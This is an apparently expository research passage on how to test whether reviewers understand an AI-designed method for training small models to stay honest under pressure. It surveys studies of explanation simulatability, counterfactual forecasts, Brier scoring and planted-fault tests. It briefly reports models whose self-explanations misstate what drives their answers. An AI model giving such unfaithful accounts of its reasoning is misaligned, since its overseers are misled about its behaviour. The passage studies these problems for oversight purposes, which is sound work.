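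LIME clearly succeeded only on the census data, where accuracy rose by 11 points, plus or minus 9. That figure pools the forward test with a test of counterfactual simulatability, in which people predict the decision on an altered input. It is also the best of ten comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would show a result this strong about 13 per cent of the time.

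Hase and Bansal also attribute the improvement in the second round entirely to the explanations, which gives the explanations a little too much credit. Students had studied the examples twice by then and were answering the same questions for a second time. A control group that restudied the examples without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition. Still, repetition should have inflated the gains, and they were small anyway.

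The experiment's wide margins of error are a weakness, because they do not rule out real effects of several points. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that an explanation helps just because it looks informative. Students rated the combined explanation among the best, but it did not measurably improve their predictions in the forward test.

### When the explanation is partly wrong

A reader of an AI-written account usually can't tell how accurate it is. The graph-sorting experiment by Baer and colleagues shows how inaccuracy affects predictions. Each graph was a wandering line with one added peak or dip, which determined its class. A coloured band showed people where to look, but not whether the feature there was a peak or a dip. For some groups, the researchers moved the band sideways so that only part of it covered the feature.

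| Overlap between band and feature | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With a 70 per cent overlap, people did hardly better than that, so making the band even worse barely lowered their accuracy. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent could be noise.

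With a fully correct band, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test graphs right, while many others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. Someone guessing would reach 16 about once in 170 attempts, so guessing can't explain 23 such scores. In the two worst groups, nobody got more than 15. An inaccurate explanation mostly reduced the number of people who understood the method, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

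People's sense of understanding fell much less than their ability to predict. With a fully correct band, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two worst bands, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, although these groups could barely predict anything. Even among people with the correct band, ratings were almost unrelated to how well they predicted, except among the good predictors.

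Every group in this experiment had an explanation, so the experiment can't measure a simulatability gain. It also can't show whether the bad bands were merely useless or drew people away from the right part of the graph. A group can score poorly because the account it read was faulty, so it makes sense for an examiner to check the account against the code before concluding that people can't understand a method.

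### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

All these participants were learning about simple systems. The best-known attempt to teach experts something an AI discovered is from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for ideas that human players might not know.

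They looked for patterns of activity that were stronger along the lines of play AlphaZero chose than along inferior ones. They kept only patterns that passed two filters. First, positions illustrating the pattern had to help a weaker version of the program choose AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. Second, the pattern had to fit AlphaZero's games better than games between human grandmasters. The first filter alone removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, so the surviving ideas were unusually easy to teach to a machine.

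Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a test in three phases. They first chose moves in one set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those positions with no explanation in words, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which makes this a forward simulation test.

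| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four participants went from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent, and each of them improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 correct moves per idea. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each idea counts as one observation, this spread implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would then be less than three standard errors from zero, which is still decent evidence for a study of four people.

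What they learned is much less clear. In these positions, AlphaZero often chose moves that a strong human would dismiss, such as a quiet queen move in the middle of an attack. After seeing a dozen, a grandmaster might have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that such experienced players look for unusual ideas anyway. The new positions may also have been easier than the old ones by chance, since each set was small and the researchers divided the positions at random.

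A control group would help with both problems. Half the players could study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then take the same test. Schut and colleagues ran this comparison with a neural network as the student, and it learned more from positions that illustrated the idea than from random ones. They had no control group of grandmasters, and world champions are hard to recruit.

Even so, this is the closest precedent for testing people on an AI-designed method. The grandmasters were the best examinees available, and they were taught material new to them and tested on positions they had not studied. The study also shows that people can learn to predict what an AI will do from worked examples alone. The grandmasters did not have to state the idea, and Schut and colleagues concede that their own descriptions may not capture it fully.

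### From classifiers to methods

Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, the AI-designed method for keeping a small model honest under pressure, produces a trained model rather than sorting things into categories, so a test case is a model or a set of questions on which nobody has tried the method yet. The examinee predicts how well the method will work in that case.

It is useless to ask people the obvious question of whether the method will improve honesty on a new set of questions. Chen and colleagues' results for their leading methods against all ten kinds of bad behaviour show this.

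| Question | Outcome for the ten methods | Score for always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model behave better on a benchmark the agents never saw? | Yes for all 10 | 100% |
| Does its score for following instructions fall? | Yes for all 10 | 100% |
| Does its general knowledge score hold up or rise? | Yes for 8 | 80% |
| Does its school maths score hold up or rise? | Yes for 7 | 70% |

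A person who had never read about any of these methods could get 35 out of 40 by assuming that AI-designed training works and makes models a bit worse at following instructions. The assumption about instructions is a good one, because ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to luck, even though each was within its own margin of error. But it has nothing to do with how any particular method works.

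Better prediction questions have answers that vary. Chen and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B for deception and four other small models for the remaining behaviours. An examiner could train the other four models with the deception method and test each on ten sets of questions, such as planted false dates, pressure that builds up over several messages, and questions in another language, giving 40 results. The examiner then finds the median improvement and asks people to predict whether each combination of model and question set scored above or below it. Someone who always answers "above" would be right about half the time.

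Chen and colleagues trained each human-designed method three times from different random starting points. Doing the same here would take only 12 half-hour runs, plus the time to score them. The repeats are useful because some outcomes will change from one run to the next. If a combination is above the line in one run and below it in another, even an examinee who fully understands the method can't know which answer to give, so the examiner should leave that combination out.

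Some combinations will be unsuitable for other reasons. A model that already resists pressure almost perfectly has little room to improve, and one that never gives a consistent answer may lack the ability that the method is supposed to protect. Chen and colleagues avoided both problems by requiring the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9, and the same rule would work here. Small differences are also a bad subject for questions because the tests may not detect them. For instance, the capability check on Chen and colleagues' 200-prompt instruction-following test would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

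The control group should get the same facts about the four models and the same worked outcomes on Gemma as the explained group, along with a sentence on what the method is for. If the control group knows nothing, the measured gain will include whatever people learn from seeing a few results. The explained group also reads how the method pairs its prompts with its answers, so any difference between the groups should come from that explanation. The agent's mini-paper works well as the explanation because it contains no results to copy.

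### How many questions are enough

Suppose an examinee gets 28 of the 40 predictions right. Whether 70 per cent is impressive depends on what someone without the explanation would get. If such a person is right with probability p on each question, and the questions are independent, the chance of at least 28 correct answers is

P(X ≥ 28) = Σ_(i=28)^40 C(40, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(40−i),

where C(40, i) is the number of ways to choose which i answers are correct.

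For someone guessing at random, p is 0.5 and the chance is about 1 in 120, so 28 is strong evidence that the examinee was doing more than guessing. But suppose the control group gets 60 per cent right from general knowledge of language models. Its members might expect a larger model to benefit more, for example, or training on facts to help more with facts than with opinions. With p = 0.6, the chance that someone without knowledge of the method would do as well rises to about 1 in 8, which is too high for the result to justify approving the method.

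Adding questions improves the test only slowly. Suppose an examinee's true rate of correct predictions is 70 per cent, and the pass mark is set so that an uninformed person passes at most one time in 20. With a 60 per cent baseline, the pass mark on 40 questions is 30, and this examinee reaches it only about three times in ten. Raising that to eight times in ten takes roughly 140 questions, compared with about 40 if the baseline is 50 per cent. Lowering the baseline with harder questions is usually less work than writing a hundred more.

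These figures are also optimistic, because the 40 outcomes aren't independent. If the method fails completely on one of the four models, all ten results for that model will be poor, and a single lucky guess about the model earns ten points. Using more models with fewer question sets each would make the test more reliable for the same number of questions, but would require more training runs. Testing more people also makes it more likely that someone will score well by luck. If 20 people take the test and all of them flip coins, there is about a 15 per cent chance that at least one scores 28 or higher. An organisation that appoints the top scorer as its expert should therefore test that person again on new cases.

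### What a good score can hide

Baer and colleagues kept people from drawing on outside knowledge by using graphs that had no labels and represented nothing. Even so, of the 23 people who predicted best, only 12 named the right pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Alignment researchers bring years of experience to a method like Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, so they could predict correctly for many more reasons unrelated to the method.

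An explanation can improve readers' predictions without helping them understand the method. *ALMANACS* gives the example of a model that usually answers correctly. An explanation that helps readers find the correct answer will also help them predict the model's answer, even if its writer knew nothing about how the model works. Similarly, an explanation of a training method could tell readers which models are generally easy to train. They would then predict results better than the control group, but they would have learned about the models and very little about the method.

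People who understand a method can still get a low score, because knowing why it works doesn't always let them predict how well it will work on a particular model. Similarly, a doctor can understand a drug and still be unsure which patients will respond to it. Testers can check for this by giving the test to the people who know the method best, such as those who have reproduced it. If they also get only 60 per cent, the questions are probably too hard to show whether anyone else understands the method.

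A high score is better evidence of understanding when the test includes cases where rules of thumb give the wrong answer. Suppose a model's ordinary answers on some topic are mostly false, and examinees are asked whether training will make it say more true things under pressure. Someone who thinks of the method as "honesty training" will say yes, but someone who remembers that the training targets come from the model's ordinary answers will say no. The two may agree on every other question in the test. If a rule of thumb gives the right answer wherever people normally use the method, ordinary cases won't expose it, so the examiner has to change the method itself.

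## Asking people to predict what changes when the method is altered

Someone who has noticed that Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing usually makes small models more honest can predict that it will probably do so again. But to predict what would happen if the examiner left the true planted statements out of the training data, they have to know that those statements are there to stop the model from learning to contradict everything.

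In counterfactual prediction, people say how the result would differ if the input, the setting or the method were changed. This tests understanding more deeply than forward simulation does, because a memorised pattern describes what happens when nothing changes and may not hold after a change.

Most research on this test alters the input to an AI model, such as the wording of a question, rather than a training method. People, or more often other AI models, read the model's explanation of its first answer and then predict its answer to the altered question.

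### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed two measures for explanations of this kind. (This is Yanda Chen of Columbia University, not the Chen whose team had AI agents do alignment research.) In one of their examples, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explains that people in Muslim-majority Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answers that pork belly is not hard to find there.

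Precision is the share of altered questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's actual answer:

precision = (1/|C|) Σ_(x in C) 1[h(x) = o(x)],

where C is the set of altered questions to which the explanation implies an answer, h(x) is the answer a reader infers and o(x) is the model's answer. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose an examiner writes ten questions about food in Morocco. The explanation has no bearing on two of them, which are about mint tea. The reader infers answers to the other eight, and GPT-4 gives the expected answer to six. Precision is 6/8, or 75 per cent.

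Generality measures how varied the questions in C are, and equals one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the total number of distinct words in the two, ignoring words like "can" and "a". For the explanation "all birds can fly", the questions "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3 and their generality is 0.67. Adding "Could a robin reach a rooftop?" creates two more pairs with no words in common, which lowers the average similarity to 1/9 and raises generality to 0.89. This measure is crude, because rewording the same question also raises it.

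An explanation needs to be both general and precise. "All birds can fly" is general, but it will lead readers to mispredict the model's answer about penguins if the model correctly outputs that penguins can't fly. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found no correlation between generality and precision.

On yes/no questions, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80 per cent. To check the measure, the researchers made the models defend answers they had rejected. Precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so the measure does detect bad explanations. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02). Different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the near-zero correlation with precision.

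The experiment had no condition without explanations, so the score of 80 per cent does not show whether the explanations helped. The models answered 76 per cent of the original questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanation and worked out the true answer might have done nearly as well.

### Whether explanations help

Four studies from 2026 did compare predictions with and without explanations, and they reached different conclusions.

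The most favourable study is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 language models short descriptions, mostly of people, and asked for yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model also explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted that model's answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The similar cases came from real records because artificial edits can produce patients who make no medical sense.

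Mayne and colleagues divide the simulatability gain by the largest gain possible, the same calculation that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used to score training methods. If the predictors' accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, they gain six of the 20 points still available, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, explanations added between 3.8 and 10.8 points, or 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

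But for 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the altered case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

People gained much less in a January study by Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They altered general-knowledge questions in seven ways. Three sets came from language models that simply wrote variations. The other four used what the researchers call pragmatic perturbations, which change what a question takes for granted or implies:

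- contradicting an assumption (if France had a president instead of a king, would the president visit Berlin?)
- replacing a key word with a related one
- changing "all" to "some"
- adding a background fact.

Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to 700 altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance, and the study had no control group. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations' effect on confidence is clearer than their effect on accuracy, although Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people.

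The type of alteration mattered more than the explanation. People predicted 82 per cent of GPT-4's answers correctly when the alteration added a background fact, but only 40 per cent when it contradicted an assumption. The second result is worse than chance, so people apparently had a wrong idea of how GPT-4 treats such questions, and the explanations didn't correct it. Some explanations made predictions worse. One volunteer first predicted correctly, then read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that it would call police work dangerous, and switched to the wrong answer.

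In June the same two researchers compared types of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three small language models answered questions about passages of text, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. There were 1,204 such pairs of questions. Some explanations were feature attributions, which point to the parts of the passage that most influenced the answer. Others were rationales written by the model that gave the answer.

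| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| Most influential sentence | 10 to 17 points |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another AI | about 2 points |
| Most influential word or phrase | about 0 |

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning should be interpreted with some caution. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama's answers, and by 18 points on average when predicting the other two models' answers. So about three quarters of the benefit came from information that helps with the passage in general, such as the fact that it never mentions the hospital in the question. The remaining quarter may reflect something particular to Llama.

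*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) found that explanations can even make predictions worse. The researchers looked for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations and had an AI agent find the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, a model misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30. The researchers then trained two models on thousands of such findings to explain their own behaviour. They gave these explanations to five other models, which predicted the effects of further edits.

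The explanations made no difference before the models were trained. After training, they helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest. The trained models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but were often wrong. Weak predictors knew so little that even an unreliable hint helped them. Strong predictors could already predict well from the conversation, and the explanation sometimes led them to abandon a correct prediction.

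| Study | Who predicted | What the explanations were about | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Five language models | Yes/no judgements on short descriptions | +4 to +11 points |
| Hong and Roth, January | 28 people | General-knowledge answers | +2 points |
| Hong and Roth, January | Two language models | General-knowledge answers | About +15 and +30 points |
| Hong and Roth, June | One language model | Answers about a passage | −1 to +24 points |
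| Karvonen and colleagues | Five language models | Strange behaviour in conversations | Up for weak predictors, down for strong ones |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the two studies used different tasks. A model that has judged a patient from nine listed features can name the two or three that mattered. Explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation is much harder, because almost anything in the text could have caused it. This seems plausible, and an AI-designed training method looks more like the second case, since its effects also have many possible causes.

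The effect of an explanation also depends on how strong the predictor is. In the January study, the weaker language model gained twice as much from explanations as the stronger one. An expert reviewer of an alignment method already knows a lot, so a confident but wrong explanation could harm their predictions more than a beginner's.

The August study also shows that success at predicting need not come with success at explaining. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to answer only yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. These models improved substantially, including on kinds of conversation they had not trained on, while training on explanations gave mixed results. A person might likewise learn to predict the effects of alterations without being able to explain them, so it makes sense to ask for a reason with each prediction.

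### Language models in place of people

In four of the five rows in that table, language models make the predictions, because they are cheap and don't get tired. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had evidence that using models is reasonable. Agreement was 0.49 between GPT-4 and human readers and 0.50 among human readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the January study, however, the language model made the same yes/no prediction as the human volunteers only about 60 per cent of the time. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Chen's readers judged whether an explanation logically implied an answer, which is close to a reading exercise. The January volunteers had to guess what GPT-4 would say, and they drew on their own ideas about how it behaves. The January task is closer to what a reviewer of a method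 has to do.

Stand-ins may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues had language models predict the decisions of classifiers, such as one that picks a person's profession from a short biography. Like Hase and Bansal, they used equal numbers of right and wrong decisions, so a stand-in that always gave the correct profession would score 50 per cent.

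On several datasets, stand-ins scored over 70 per cent without any explanations or examples. Half of the classifier's decisions in the test were wrong, so even if the stand-ins predicted every correct decision, they must have matched at least 40 per cent of the mistakes (20 of 50 points). The usual precaution of balancing right and wrong decisions therefore doesn't remove the advantage of background knowledge if the stand-in and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes.

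Explanations changed the predictions very little. For the class "dentist", one technique produced sensible words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", the American dental degree, while another produced "Professor" and "Ph.D." as signs that someone was not a dentist. The stand-in averaged 71.2 per cent with either technique.

Researchers can replace the names of the professions with labels like "Class 0" so that the stand-in can't answer from general knowledge, but then an explanation can help just by revealing which profession each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that revealed only this. It beat every real technique, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Their stand-ins had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step. Larger models may make better use of explanations, but they also know more and may need the explanations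 even less.

Language models standing in for people are still useful for trying out a test beforehand, though only a reviewer's own answers can show whether that reviewer understands the method. The examiner can give several models the control group's material, without the mini-paper, and ask them the questions. If most of them answer a question correctly, people can probably guess the answer too, so the examiner should replace the question.

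### Forecasting the effect of an alteration

The examiner can alter a training method, retrain the model and measure what changes. The alteration can remove a part (an ablation), change a quantity or an ingredient, or test a case at the edge of what the method was designed for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report no ablations of Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, so neither the examinee nor an AI assistant can look up the results. The following are possible questions.

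| Alteration | Will this happen? | Relevant reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the true planted statements | The model contradicts true statements more often | Contradicting everything would now satisfy the training |
| Leave out all planted statements | The model gives in to offers of a tip more often | Training on pressured questions continues, so perhaps not |
| Leave out the formatting examples | The model obeys harmless instructions less often | They are there to protect this ability |
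| Use a quarter of the examples | The model gives in to pressure more often | Hard to say without a trial |
| Plant "the capital of Australia is Sydney" instead of "Paris" | The trained model corrects it less often | It practised only on cruder errors |
| Plant a falsehood that the model believes | The trained model corrects it less often | It learned to defend its own answers |

For each question, the examinee writes down a probability and a one-sentence reason, and hands them in before anyone runs the experiments. Otherwise, people can easily look at a result and feel they had expected it all along.

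A question about whether a behaviour will occur "more often" needs a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues asked whether an edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more, counted it as false if the change was 15 or less, and excluded results in between. Training methods usually have smaller effects, so an examiner might ask about a change of 20 points, count 30 or more as true and 10 or less as false, and exclude the rest. Without such a gap, a one-point difference between two noisy measurements could decide whether a forecast was right.

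Repeated runs matter for the same reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same language model can give different answers to the same input, and argues against treating a single run as definitive. Retraining adds more variation. Running the unaltered method and each of the first four alterations three times makes 15 runs, which take seven and a half hours on one chip, plus time for scoring. The last two questions can be tested without retraining, by giving new prompts to the models that the unaltered method produced.

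People should forecast one behaviour at a time rather than the original experiment's overall score, because failure on just one of the three sets of questions reduces that score to zero.

Alterations that have no effect are as important to include as those with a large effect. If removing part of a method nearly always made it worse, people could score well by guessing that every time. To prevent this, the examiner can run more alterations than the test needs and, before looking at any examinee's answers, choose about equal numbers of true and false claims about their effects. The false claims should still be plausible. Karvonen and colleagues took theirs from hypotheses that the AI investigator had selected as promising enough to test but that turned out to be wrong.

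### Scoring the forecasts

Marking forecasts as right or wrong throws away the difference between "probably" and "certainly". A proper scoring rule keeps it, and is designed so that people get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

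where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability that claim i is true, and oᵢ is 1 if it turns out true and 0 if not. Lower is better. Someone who is certain and right every time scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

To see why honesty pays, suppose an examinee believes that a claim is true with probability q but writes down p. The score they should expect is

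q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

They can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If the examiner instead scored answers by the plain distance between p and the outcome, anyone who believed 70 per cent would expect a better score from writing 100.

Here is a worked case with invented results for the six questions.

| Alteration | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
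|---|---|---|---|
| No true planted statements | 0.9 | True | 0.01 |
| No planted statements at all | 0.3 | False | 0.09 |
| No formatting examples | 0.7 | False | 0.49 |
| A quarter of the examples | 0.5 | True | 0.25 |
| "Sydney" instead of "Paris" | 0.8 | True | 0.04 |
| Falsehood the model believes | 0.6 | True | 0.16 |

The errors add up to 1.04, so the Brier score is 1.04/6 = 0.17, which is better than 0.25. Nearly half of the total error comes from one confident mistake about the formatting examples.

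The examiner should also balance true and false claims, so that nobody can score well by giving the same answer every time. Someone who believes that every part matters and always says 90 per cent would score 0.14 if five of the six claims were true, which is better than the thoughtful examinee's score above. If three of the six were true, the same person would score 0.41.

In January, Hong and Roth found that people became much more confident but hardly more accurate. A Brier score can reveal this problem. Suppose someone is right 61 per cent of the time and says they are 70 per cent sure. After reading an explanation, they are right 63 per cent of the time but say they are 90 per cent sure. Accuracy alone would show a small improvement, but their expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.31.

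Six forecasts are far too few to judge one person. Someone who says 70 per cent each time, and is right 70 per cent of the time, has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Even with 40 independent forecasts, the standard error of the first person's score is about 0.03, so it would be hard to tell the two apart. An examiner who can't test more alterations should compare groups or rely more on examinees' reasons.

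### How well experts predict research results

A bad score may mean the examinee doesn't understand the method, or that nobody can predict this kind of result. Evidence on methods designed by people suggests that the second explanation is a serious possibility.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors, tested whether experts can tell which of two AI research ideas will work better. Each question gave a research goal, two competing ideas and the benchmarks that would decide between them. Twenty-five experts in natural language processing judged 45 pairs of ideas from their field. The researchers chose these pairs because they were challenging. The experts were right on 48.9 per cent of them, about the same as chance. An AI system that the researchers built for the task was right on 64.4 per cent.

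These figures correspond to 22 and 29 pairs out of 45, so neither is precise. A group that was right 60 per cent of the time would do as badly as the experts about once in 12 attempts. An easier selection of pairs would probably have raised the experts' score. Still, they were judging ideas from their own field, and the result shows no clear sign of skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) notes that the task is difficult partly because a new and well-argued idea can still fail in practice.

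The AI system's score suggests that the outcomes were at least partly predictable, since guessing would get at least 29 of 45 right only about once in 27 attempts. So the questions only partly explain the experts' failure. But the system may have learned patterns across many papers, such as which kinds of idea tend to do well on which benchmarks, without understanding why those ideas work.

Choosing between two ideas also differs from forecasting an ablation because people have to compare two whole methods, often with little in common. An ablation changes only one part of a method, and the examinee knows what that part is supposed to do. Ablations should therefore be easier to forecast, although the experiment with idea pairs can't show how much easier.

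An examiner can measure this directly by giving the same people a similar test on a method that a person designed. The best human proposal against deception is a good candidate, because it has the same core idea as Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested it on the same model. If reviewers predict the effects of changes to the human method well but do badly on the AI's method, they probably don't understand something specific to the AI's method. If they do badly on both, the scores give no reason to think that they understand the AI's method any less than the human one.

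## Asking people to find faults planted in the method

When people predict the effect of a change, the examiner tells them what the change is, but reviewers have to notice real mistakes themselves. A reviewer who knows what the true planted statements are for might still not notice that they are missing from a document.

A planted fault is an error that an examiner deliberately puts into a method or its description to see whether the examinee finds it. The examiner mixes the faulty copies with sound ones that also differ from the original, but harmlessly. If every copy were faulty, an examinee could find the fault by objecting to every step, or by remembering the original and spotting the change without knowing why it matters.

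1. Write down what each part of the method is for. Then write about ten alterations that would defeat one of those purposes, and about ten that would leave them all intact.
2. Put each alteration in its own copy, in the code as well as the description. Otherwise people can find it by comparing the two.
3. Train a model with each altered version. Call a copy faulty only if the damage shows up, and sound only if it doesn't.
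4. Shuffle the copies. For each one, ask whether it is faulty, which step is wrong and what would happen to the trained model.

For Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, training 20 versions three times each would take 30 hours on one chip, plus the time to score them.

### A wrong number and a wrong idea

A careful reader can find a surface fault, such as a typo or an inconsistent number, without knowing how the method works. In the mini-paper for Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, the model trains on eight examples at a time and updates after every two batches, for an effective batch size of 16. The examiner could change the 16 to 32 in the text but not in the code. Readers can catch this by multiplying eight by two, and if asked about its consequences, they should answer that it has none. Faults like this show whether people read the text closely, so the examiner should score them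 separately from the rest.

Only someone who knows why a step is there would notice a deeper fault. Chen and colleagues reprint the agent's reason for placing true and false statements in identical texts, which is that the model can then go by only the truth of the statement. In the faulty copy, false statements follow the words "Continue this passage truthfully" and true ones follow "Carry on from here", so the model can go by the wording instead. The examiner deletes the remark about identical texts and adds that varied wording should help the model generalise.

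The change leaves no inconsistency on the page and even sounds like an improvement, but it lets the model learn to correct whatever follows the first wording and accept whatever follows the second, true or not. A matching copy without the fault uses "Carry on from here" for both kinds of statement. People who only notice that the wording is new will flag both copies, while people who know why the texts had to match will flag only the faulty one.

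This fault might not lower the method's deception score, since a model that corrects everything does well on questions that contain only false statements. To confirm that the fault does harm, the examiner would have to put true statements after the first wording and count how often the model contradicts them.

### Scoring hits and false alarms together

The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty copies that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound copies that they flag. The simplest combined score is H − F. It averages 0 for someone who flags copies at random, however many they flag, and is 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. Here are invented results for three examinees who each judged ten faulty and ten sound copies.

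| Examinee | Faulty copies flagged | Right step named | Sound copies flagged | H − F | Chance of doing as well at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 1 in 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 35 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 in 10 |

The last column supposes that someone flags the same number of copies but picks them blindly. B flagged seven of the 20, so the chance that at least six of them would be faulty is

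[C(10, 6) × C(10, 1) + C(10, 7)] / C(20, 7) = 2,220 / 77,520 ≈ 0.029.

Without sound copies, A would have come first. But A flagged nearly everything and usually blamed the wrong step.

C is harder to judge, because they may understand less than B or may just be more reluctant to call a copy faulty. Asking for the probability that each copy is faulty helps to separate these explanations. The examiner then takes all 100 pairs of one faulty and one sound copy and counts how often the faulty one got the higher probability. Guessing gives 50 per cent. A cautious person states lower probabilities for both kinds of copy, which leaves the order unchanged.

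If an examinee reports a fault that wasn't planted, the examiner should check whether it is real before counting it as a false alarm. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers. Human experts checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263. At that rate, the average paper would contain nearly four real mistakes.

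The agent had the model train twice on the planted false statements, but the mini-paper mentions no such doubling for the true ones. An examinee might also reasonably object that this could tilt the model towards contradicting people. Nobody has tested whether it does, so the examinee shouldn't lose marks for raising the objection.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

The best evidence on how well experts find faults comes from medical journals. In a trial published as *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two errors; 16 per cent found none, and nobody found more than five.

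Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither affected the number of errors they found. But reviewers who didn't know who the authors were were less likely to recommend rejection, so a reviewer's verdict can shift for reasons unrelated to the faults they noticed. This is a reason to score the faults people name and not just whether they would approve the method.

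Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer was to assess three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 per cent.

Some reviewers had training between papers, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference. A later review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, covered ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. A reviewer who does badly on a planted-fault test is therefore unlikely to improve much after a short general course. Teaching the method itself might work better, but these trials didn't test that.

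The number of errors found varied widely between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same independent 29 per cent chance of finding each error, it would be about 1.4. Some reviewers must have been more skilled or tried harder than others, which suggests that this kind of test can detect differences between people.

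Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, where the way patients are assigned to treatments favours one group. More than 60 per cent of reviewers who rejected a paper spotted this flaw, compared with less than 40 per cent of those who did not reject it. Every medical reviewer learns to look for it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. Reviewers of a new AI-designed method have no list of its typical flaws, so they might do worse than the medical reviewers did.

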